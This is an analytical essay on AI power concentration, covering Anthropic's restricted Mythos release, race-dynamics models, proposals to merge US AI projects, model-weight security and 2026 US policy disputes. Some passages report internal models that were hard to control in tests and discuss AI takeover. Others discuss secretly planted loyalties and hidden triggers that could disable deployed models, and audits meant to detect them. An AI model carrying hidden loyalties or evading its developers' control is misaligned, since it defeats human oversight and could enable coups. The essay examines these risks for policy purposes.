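Anthropic had already tried something close to Forethought's advice on hacking. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, for which it set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026). Willison (2026) quotes the company's reasoning that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely. Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to prepare.

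The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. By then the company was adding about 150 organisations, including power, water and telecommunications companies and healthcare providers. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that, by the company's estimate, a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

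Glasswing shows that a developer can put a dangerous capability to defensive use without releasing it to everyone. It is harder to tell how much safer this made the world, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, and some of these flaws might have been found without Mythos. Masnick and Gellis relay a more measured opinion from people in the industry, who found the tool good and useful but "not magical".

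The programme's effect on the distribution of power is also mixed. Anthropic shared the capability with others, and everyone who uses the repaired software benefits. But several of the launch partners already dominated the markets for chips and cloud computing, and they got months of access to a model that their smaller competitors could not use. If the model helped them with other work, it may have widened their lead.

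More importantly, the partners had access to the model but not its weights. The roughly 200 organisations were not independent checks, because they all depended on Anthropic, which could be made to cut them off, as the June controls showed. In a struggle for power, outsiders could lose the model just when they needed it, while the company or the government kept it. Giving trusted partners the weights would prevent this but would also create many more opportunities for theft. A compromise would be to give the weights to very few partners, in different countries, with enough security and computing power to protect and run them.

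### Models that never leave the company

Some Anthropic and OpenAI employees now favour a much tighter restriction than Glasswing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios on 24 November that many people at the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models were safe to release. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources. They described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

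One proposal would keep the most capable AI inside the companies that develop it and let customers benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. A drug company might get help with its research but be unable to use the underlying model for anything else. The developer could still use the model for any purpose, including political strategy and building the next model. Safety would be the justification for this exclusive access, and the public might accept the arrangement for longer if the safety case were strong.

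Keeping a model internal would not even remove the danger of AI takeover. A model that its developer cannot control might do as much harm inside the company as outside, especially if it helps to train its successor. Internal-only use protects mainly against misuse by outsiders, such as hackers and terrorists. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and pointed out that the company had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

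Mills's anonymous sources described a debate rather than a decision, and neither company has announced a policy of permanent internal use. Two dozen people are also too few to show what most employees think. But there is a gap between internal and public models. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, using a version of Claude that was not yet available outside the company.

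Cotra's proposed rule that companies must sell any model they use internally would close this gap. A company with a model too dangerous to sell would have to stop using it, which would make both exclusive access and AI takeover less likely. But the company might instead persuade itself that the model was safe enough and release it too early. Forethought's less drastic fallback would give auditors, government testers and employees from several teams access to the internal model, and outsiders would monitor what the company used it for. The public would still have to wait for access, but a chief executive who asked the model for help with a coup would find it much harder to keep the request secret.

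## Whether merging projects would slow the race

A company that fears losing customers to a rival has a reason to release a model before finishing the safety work. Supporters of a single project expect a merger to remove this pressure and to make model weights harder to steal. If they are right on both counts, the gain in safety might justify some extra concentration of power at home, but if they are wrong, the country would accept that danger for little benefit.

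### How rivals trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this pressure with a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

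A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means that ability matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

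When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. Two teams each choose 0.5, and the risk is 50 per cent. If five teams each chose 0.5, a team that cut its safety by 0.01 would gain 0.005 from its better chance of winning and lose only 0.002 from the higher risk of disaster, so it would keep cutting. The loss is small because a team with many rivals seldom wins, so its own safety level seldom affects the outcome.

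These figures seem to favour a merger if enmity stays the same, but the formula depends only on *e* multiplied by *n*. Four teams with an enmity of 0.5 run the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. A merger that halved the number of teams would therefore leave the risk unchanged if it also doubled the enmity between those that remained, which could happen if the merger turned a commercial rivalry into a contest between governments.

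In this model, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each of the two teams knows its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances. The risk is still 67 per cent if the teams know each other's capabilities too. In that case the stronger team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so it is less careful when its rival is close.

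Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The one exception is that extra teams can make it safer when teams know only their own capabilities and ability matters a great deal. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams but 1.3 per cent for five. This happens because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

The model leaves out much of what Hadshar and Davidson rely on to defend separate projects. It has no government to punish carelessness and no customers who prefer safer products. In it, all teams are equally hostile to one another, so the model cannot represent several American companies that compete mildly with each other and fiercely with China. Readers discussing the model on the forum LessWrong, under the heading *AI arms race*, suggested adding a regulator and pointed out that an AI system may have to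 be safe in some respects to be useful at all.

In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson suggest that competition could lead companies to publish safety research and build safer products. A commenter replied that nothing like this had happened so far. In 2025 the same commenter added that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that the commenter and many other customers had switched to them because they were more capable. One of the two agreed that this weakened the argument, but did not expect an ordinary government project to do much better.

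The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence yet of how well these work in the long run.

### Slowing down without merging

Newer models separate the effect of having rivals from the effect of having no common rule. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan considers three companies in the period after AI can automate machine-learning programming but before it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. It has three reasons to hurry: it gets its reward sooner, it bears only part of the risk its speed creates, and arriving first improves its chance of dominating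 the market.

When the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1 per cent. If Gan removes the contest for the market first, more than 90 per cent of the difference in risk disappears. The contest accounts for 65 per cent of the difference when Gan averages over the order in which the causes are removed. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are not a forecast. They suggest that the wish to beat competitors matters more than impatience.

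A merger would end the contest between the three companies, but in Gan's slower scenario they stay separate and follow one rule. The model therefore supports coordination but doesn't show that the companies need to merge. Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the same pace if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, though, foreign rivals and malicious users would also read them.

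Weaker measures do much less in this model. On 29 September 2026, five leading AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia promised safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has no penalties or limit on speed, and Gan expects it not to slow the race. Even requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would reduce the risk only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Restraint by a single company also achieves little, because its rivals only partly slow down in response.

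The leading American companies are now so close that any of them would lose ground by holding back. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on this index when it came out on 9 November 2026, up from 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress. Eight days later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Fable 5.2. These scores cover public models, and the companies' internal models could be further apart.

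Anthropic slowed down anyway, putting off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

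The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, presumably because competitors carry on and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research. This is a modelled estimate, but it fits Gan's result. If a single project stopped for six weeks, it would have no domestic competitors to make up the time, and the same would be true if several companies all had to stop together. However, Anthropic announced the delay only eleven days after going public, so competition still left it some freedom to be careful.

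Companies might even agree to slow down without government involvement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose their speed at every moment, with the danger growing as AI capabilities get further ahead of what is known to be safe. If the firms are level with each other, both can pause while capabilities are only a little beyond the safe limit. Both race once capabilities are far beyond it, so an agreement has to come early. Faster safety research does not rule out a race, even when safety advances almost as quickly as capabilities can.

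Gan also reports a result by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) that firms find it harder to keep to a slow pace if they can hide their capabilities. This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model knowledge of rivals raises the risk. The results probably differ because teams in that model choose a safety level once, whereas firms in the newer work can watch each other and respond. A firm that can see its rival pause has less reason to fear being cheated. Inspections could therefore provide some of the benefit expected from a merger.

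*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which competition drives firms to build and release AI as fast as possible even though they expect to end up worse off. In the paper's model, verification slows the race during development but makes it less stable in the final stage, when one firm might break out ahead of the rest.

Hadshar and Davidson want regulators to slow the race. One option in their note would let several companies compete but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. A commenter objected that regulation this intrusive amounts to centralisation. One of the two replied that the word should mean a single organisation doing all the pre-training, since that is what concentrates power. The distinction is useful here because a regulator could slow every company without owning the models.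 But it would have to understand the models well enough to know when to refuse approval, and the companies would have strong reasons to lobby it.

### The effect on China

A merged American project would still have a foreign rival. Forethought argues that the pressure to race China depends largely on the size of the American lead. A country a year ahead, unlike one a month ahead, can stop for six months to study a dangerous model and still finish first. Moving faster now could therefore let the United States move slowly later, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is especially valuable. Pooling American chips in one project might lengthen the lead.

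Hadshar and Davidson see several ways that merging projects could fail to slow the race. China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to hold the Americans back by blockading Taiwan. The American project could lose time to bureaucracy and have fewer new ideas. It might also refuse to pause when a pause was needed. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to explain why the project should stop, even if it was far ahead.

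The best open-weight models are Chinese and currently trail the leading American models by some months, so a merger that disrupted American work for a year could erase that lead. A shortage of chips might limit China's response. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including centres abroad. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such centres entirely. If other Chinese developers would slow down as much, China could be unable to keep pace with a merged project even if it wanted to.

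One commenter on the Forethought note thought it had missed the main effect of a merger, which would be to slow AI progress massively. The commenter compared AI with nuclear fusion, where progress supposedly almost stopped after public money went into one large type of reactor. Others replied that fusion had first needed better magnets and electronics. The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for either side, since hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it began. A co-author of the note conceded that a slowdown would leave more time for alignment, but did not want it to come from bureaucracy that also made the project less competent. The co-author also agreed with another commenter that one project would be much easier to stop than several.

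A longer American lead could also make China less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in a simulated race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position. It found that falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes such a game. In each round a player moves either one step safely, at a cost, or one and a half steps unsafely, which raises the chance of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader takes the prize. Governments are not players in a short game, but the result is a reason not to assume that only the leader's behaviour matters.

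### Why a race might defeat its purpose

Katzke and Futerman think a race would be dangerous even if the United States stayed well ahead. Supporters of a race expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. That advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival. If China could steal the project's work, the American lead would disappear. If it could not, it might attack the data centres before the project was complete. Tighter security would make espionage less likely but an attack more tempting, and putting everything in one place would give the attacker an easier target.

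They consider three ways the United States might escape this problem. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The project might stay secret, which they think is unlikely given its size. Or China might believe it could win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

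Katzke and Futerman call such a race a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Many people instead treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

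If a government thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above one-ninth (about 11 per cent). With these scores, the governments would need only a little trust in each other, and inspections could be far from perfect. But the scores are only illustrative. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to exceed 50 per cent, and if it were worth more than 10, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. The conclusion therefore depends on both governments believing that even the winner of a race would probably suffer.

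Some officials may choose to race despite the risk of losing control. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the government holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will go ahead. An American merger announced as a way to win would raise China's estimate of the chance that the United States will build superintelligence if China holds back, and so make restraint less likely on both sides.

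Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements do not suggest that it is trying to get there first. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from American technology companies, which stand to gain from it. The US government has also been inconsistent, allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, but if the paper is right, merging projects to win a race could instead start one.

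*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* names three dangers for the United States: losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, points out that the case for racing requires some other country to be racing or likely to, since otherwise there is no urgent need to race.

Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead would leave time to make AI safe. They reply that the United States would have to build superintelligence without provoking a preventive attack, and then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. It would also have to be willing to spend its lead on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that China would attack, because Chinese officials may dismiss superintelligence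 as science fiction, and striking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research would be an extraordinary gamble. An attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, or if a crisis over Taiwan came first.

One recommendation is that countries share AI safety research with their rivals. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have harmed Americans too. Likewise, no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Governments could share this research whether they had one project or several, although some safety techniques might also help a rival build more capable AI.

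### Whether one project would keep its secrets

The other claimed benefit of a merger is security. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help, developers may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. That is a reason for the government to help, but it could help several companies without merging them. *Safety Features* also warns that a careless or insecure central project could do more damage to national security than the present arrangement.

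Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems to protect and more money and government expertise to protect them. But it would also attract more determined thieves. If the United States merged its developers, it would signal to China that AI mattered more than almost anything else, and attacks might then begin earlier, before the project's defences were ready.

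Commenters disputed both parts of this. One argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and another illustrated this with numbers. Suppose a spy agency has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights from one central project. If dividing its efforts among three projects cut its chance against each to 33 per cent, it would still have a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Three projects would be as secure as one only if the chance against each were about 21 per cent or less.

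This calculation treats the three attempts as independent. If the same government agency protected all three companies in the same way, a method of theft might work against all of them or none, and the combined risk would be closer to the risk for a single company. A thief also gains less from stealing the weights of a model that is a year behind the best. However, separate projects can check one another's power only if their models are nearly equal, and then any of the models would be worth stealing.

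A commenter also objected that the note compared a powerful central project with weaker separate ones. If the projects were equally capable, China would have the same incentive to steal from either, and the central project would be better protected. One of the note's authors replied that the merger itself would change China's behaviour by showing how important the Americans considered AI. The exchange led the authors to change "incentive" to "motivation". How strongly China would react is uncertain.

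Hiring more staff could also cancel some of the benefit of merging. In an example from the discussion, three companies with 100 employees each become a government project with 1,000. The project is only one organisation to defend, but it has more than three times as many people whom a spy could bribe or blackmail. If total staff stayed the same, the merged project would probably be easier to defend, since it would need to check one set of software instead of three.

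One of the authors thought the better test was whether several projects could be secure enough, even if a single project would be more secure. The author expected that the government could bring two to five projects up to Security Level 4, and perhaps Level 5, the highest level. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes Level 5 as what a developer needs to defend against the most capable states, and says reaching it could take five years of research. If so, even a single project might not reach Level 5 before its models became dangerous.

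Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China. Better security would keep most criminals and small states from stealing the model weights, but China has the skill and money to keep trying and would have a stronger motive than before. A merger would therefore reduce proliferation but do little to protect the American lead.

### What would settle the question

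Some of this disagreement could be tested. The government could hire one team of expert attackers to try to steal model weights from several companies it protects and from a secure government site. If the companies resisted the attacks about as well as the government site did, security would be a poor reason to merge them. If only the government site resisted, Aschenbrenner's argument would be much stronger.

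The government could also set a binding limit on how fast all the leading companies may train more capable models, and have inspectors enforce it. The White House Accord does not limit speed, so it can't show whether such a rule would work. If the companies complied and their progress slowed, a merger would do little more to control domestic racing. If they found ways around the limit, or the inspectors could not understand what they were inspecting, regulation would look like a much weaker substitute for a merger.

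China's reaction is harder to test safely. Analysts could watch how it responds to smaller American steps, such as large defence contracts for AI. Signs that China was pooling its developers' chips or moving their research into secret facilities would support the fear that a merger would provoke it. But China might do these things for other reasons, and if analysts saw no such signs, they still wouldn't know how it would respond to a full merger.

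Even good results on all these points would not show that a merged project would use its lead to slow down. Its founders could make that more likely by specifying in advance which test results would require a halt to training and who outside the project could enforce it. Without such a commitment, a merger might end the race among American companies but leave the project racing China just as hard.

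## Measures that shift power between companies and governments

Usually only a government has the authority to enforce a binding limit on AI companies. An official who wanted to seize power could use that same authority. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that some measures against power grabs may therefore only shift the risk from one actor to another.

### Hadshar's two cases

Government oversight can restrain AI companies, but it can also give a president leverage over them. Inspectors who can examine training runs might catch an executive planting a secret loyalty in a model, and a regulator who can delay releases might keep that model out of the army. But if the president controls the regulator, the president learns early what every company's best models can do. The president can also threaten to delay a release until the company supplies a version without safeguards, and a company that would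 otherwise have refused might give in.

Hadshar's other case is the alignment audit. An audit that exposes a secret loyalty takes away one way for an executive to stage a coup, but it might also take away a way to stop one. A well-intentioned company could hide a loyalty in the models it sells to the government so that it could deactivate them if officials used them to seize power, and auditors would find that loyalty too. Hadshar sees a similar difficulty with software that helps people coordinate, because plotters could also use it.

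Hadshar does not think there is a robust answer to whether people should put more trust in unchecked companies or an extremely powerful government. Some would rather have Google as dictator of the world than the US government, because they expect Google to be more competent. Others would choose the government because it represents people and has stronger checks on it. But few real measures require such a choice. Most lower one risk and raise another, and the size of each change matters more than a general preference for companies or governments.

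### An example with invented figures

Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that a company leader seizes power and a 6 per cent chance that someone in government does. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If only one of them can succeed, the total risk is 10 per cent. New government oversight then halves the company risk to 2 per cent.

If oversight also raises the government risk to 7.5 per cent, the total falls to 9.5 per cent and the measure has helped a little. If the government risk rises to 9 per cent, the total rises to 11 per cent and the measure has backfired. The measure breaks even at a government risk of 8 per cent, because the two points added to that risk cancel the two points taken off the company risk.

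More generally, let *C* and *G* be the company and government risks before the measure. If oversight cuts *C* by a fraction *r* and raises *G* by a fraction *g*, the total risk falls only if *g* is less than *rC*/*G*. Here that limit is (0.5 × 4)/6, or one-third. Because the limit depends on the starting risks, two people who agree about what oversight does can still disagree about whether to have it. In the table below, oversight always halves the company risk and raises the government risk by a quarter.

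| Company and government risk before | Company and government risk after | Total before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 8% and 2% | 4% and 2.5% | 10% → 6.5% |
| 4% and 6% | 2% and 7.5% | 10% → 9.5% |
| 2% and 8% | 1% and 10% | 10% → 11% |

People may also disagree about which outcome is worse. Someone who considers a company dictatorship twice as bad as a government one would count the two-point cut in company risk as four points, and would accept a government risk of up to 10 per cent.

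The example leaves out power grabs by a company and a head of government acting together, which nonplus considers one of the two largest routes. Oversight might expose a deal between them, or it might give them a reason to meet in private. If the chance of a joint power grab started at 3 per cent and oversight raised it to 4, the half-point gain in the middle row would become a half-point loss.

Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. Longview Philanthropy concedes that the field lacks detailed forecasts of how power might become concentrated. Experiments could help estimate *r* and *g*. One team could play an executive who tries to plant a loyalty in a test model, sometimes with inspectors watching and sometimes without. If successes fell from 40 in 100 attempts without inspectors to 20 in 100 with them, that would support the assumption that oversight halves the risk. Another team could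 play officials with a regulator's powers and try to pressure volunteers at a mock company into handing over a model without safeguards.

The starting risks are harder to estimate. Elected leaders have often extended their own powers illegally, whereas companies have rarely taken over countries. But no company has had a workforce of AI systems that obey its chief executive, so an estimate of *C* based on history may be too low. Researchers could use records from other industries to see how often officials use licences and contracts against political opponents, and how often courts stop them.

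Current events can also change the estimates. Longview Philanthropy wants to fund people to track how governments use AI in critical functions, how frontier developers change their internal policies, and how the two deal with each other, especially when officials apply pressure or make secret agreements. With this information and the middle row's starting risks, forecasters would only have to judge whether oversight would raise the government risk by more than a third, rather than estimate every number precisely.

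### A company's hidden veto

The company in Hadshar's audit case means well, but it would still hold a secret power over the country's army. Its veto would make the models obey the company instead of military commanders, and an executive planning a coup would want that same obedience. Auditors could not tell a protective loyalty from a dangerous one by examining the model, because the difference lies in the intentions of whoever can trigger it. Those intentions can change when the company gets a new chief executive. A foreign spy who stole the trigger could disable the army in a war.

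A hidden veto is also a poor deterrent, since a president who doesn't know about it has no reason to fear it. If the company hints that the veto exists, the government will search for it or buy from someone else. The company's unelected executives would also have to decide, probably within hours and without court review, whether an operation was a coup or a lawful response to an emergency.

Still, if the legislature, the courts and the generals had all failed, a hidden veto might be the last obstacle to a dictatorship. For it to work, a company would have to install it, keep it hidden, recognise the coup and dare to act. If each step had an even chance of success, the veto would work about 6 per cent of the time. Tolerating hidden loyalties for that reason would also protect every executive who had planted one for worse reasons. The case for audits therefore holds despite Hadshar's objection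 in countries where other checks still work, but it is weaker where the head of state has already removed them.

However, audits could shift risk in another way, because an audit for hidden objectives compares a model's behaviour with what its developer says it should do. If a president openly orders a company to build models that obey the president personally, the models would pass because their objective isn't hidden. Longview Philanthropy's call for proposals warns of "singular loyalties", whether secret or open, and suggests that companies publish the specifications of models intended for government, military or internal use. Auditors and the public could then object to the specification itself, as well as to any departure from it.

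It also matters who receives the audit results. If auditors report only to the president's staff, those officials learn which companies could resist them, and perhaps how to plant a loyalty that the auditors would miss. Having auditors also report to a legislative committee and the other developers greatly reduces this advantage.

### Verification tools and control of training

Auditors would need tools to check that nobody has tampered with a model. Longview Philanthropy fears that these could become "a tool for state control over model training".

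One of these tools is an independent registry of digital fingerprints. A customer computes the fingerprint of the weights it has received and compares it with the registered one. This protects the customer as long as registration is automatic. But if a law allows data centres to run only registered models, and an official decides which models to register, the registry becomes a licensing system. The official could refuse to register a model because it declines to help with surveillance or its answers embarrass the government.

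Auditable logs of training data carry a similar danger. They can help auditors find examples that someone inserted to create a loyalty in a model. But an official could also use them to see how a company taught its model to refuse certain orders, and then demand that the company undo that training.

Designers could limit both dangers. The registry could hold only fingerprints, accept every model and let anyone look one up, so that its operator would have nothing to withhold. Companies could keep the training logs and open them to auditors for stated purposes, with a judge's approval required for anything further. Longview Philanthropy suggests similar limits on purpose and access for records of how government agencies use AI. A public list of every change officials asked a company to make would also help, although a government could try to classify it. These limits would slow audits, which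 a country may need to complete quickly when it suspects a plot.

### Four American cases

In the United States, companies, legislators and the White House are already contesting the balance of power between business and government. Four cases from 2026 would each shift it in a different direction.

The most sweeping proposal is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor frontier models throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Companies that broke the rules would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.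 Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, adds that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment and calls the agency the Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The companies would clearly lose power under this bill. A ban that worked would lower both risks, because the government could not misuse superintelligence if nobody built it. But the department's discretion over everything else would shift power to the government. Part of the definition of superintelligence covers systems that match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and officials would have to decide which models fit. A president would normally choose the department's head, and the expert board in the summary only gives advice. Sanders and Casar do not specify in the summary whether the ban on any "person or entity" would cover the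 armed forces. If it did not, the government might become the only organisation allowed to build the most dangerous AI.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses and will take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, but Trump could still veto the bill.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would do much more to protect companies from the executive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a risk would justify blocking a model only if it were foreseeable, imminent and above the bill's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register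 with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Companies could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that this power would be hard to use. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving it available. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock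 of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

This draft would make it harder for a president to punish a company by blocking its models. Hashim thinks that is its purpose, since the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible check on official abuse. But the draft does little about power grabs by companies. A model secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive would not be evading the developer's controls, because it would be doing what the chief executive wanted. A bloodless coup might not injure 50 people either. Hashim credits the draft with good rules on company security and automated AI research, which could make secret tampering harder.

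The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require evaluators to hold licences. Licensing would make bad audits less likely, but would give whoever issued the licences some influence over the evaluators. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force without specifying its powers (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The period ends on 12 February 2027. The members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on hacking, biological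 threats and control of AI models, but did not discuss new laws or rules.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also names Vice-President Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as leaders. None of them is a judge or a member of Congress. Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and ways to bypass their safeguards.

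Here the executive mainly gains information. Early warnings could help it contain an out-of-control model. They would also tell a few officials about weaknesses in the companies' models, which those officials could exploit before anyone fixed them. Sending the same reports to a congressional committee would make such exploitation harder to hide. The leaders have also warned companies that they will not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". Without a law that defines these offences, companies can't be sure what the executive will punish, so they have a reason to please it.

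Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the company's bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance is different because the government was acting as a customer. Anthropic had already relaxed some of its other terms for national-security work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the chronology from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and on 26 February the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

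The courts in California and Washington reached opposite results because they ruled on separate legal designations (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The designation that the appeals court upheld also covers defence contractors when they use Claude for Pentagon work. Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

The Pentagon's argument was reasonable, since it would be odd for a company to decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. But the executive's lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret. Anthropic's terms were at least public, unlike the hidden veto in Hadshar's example. If Congress banned the same uses, the limits would no longer depend on one company's principles, and the government could not remove them by changing suppliers.

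Trump extended the Pentagon's position to the rest of the national-security agencies on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders them to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant waivers for up to a year.

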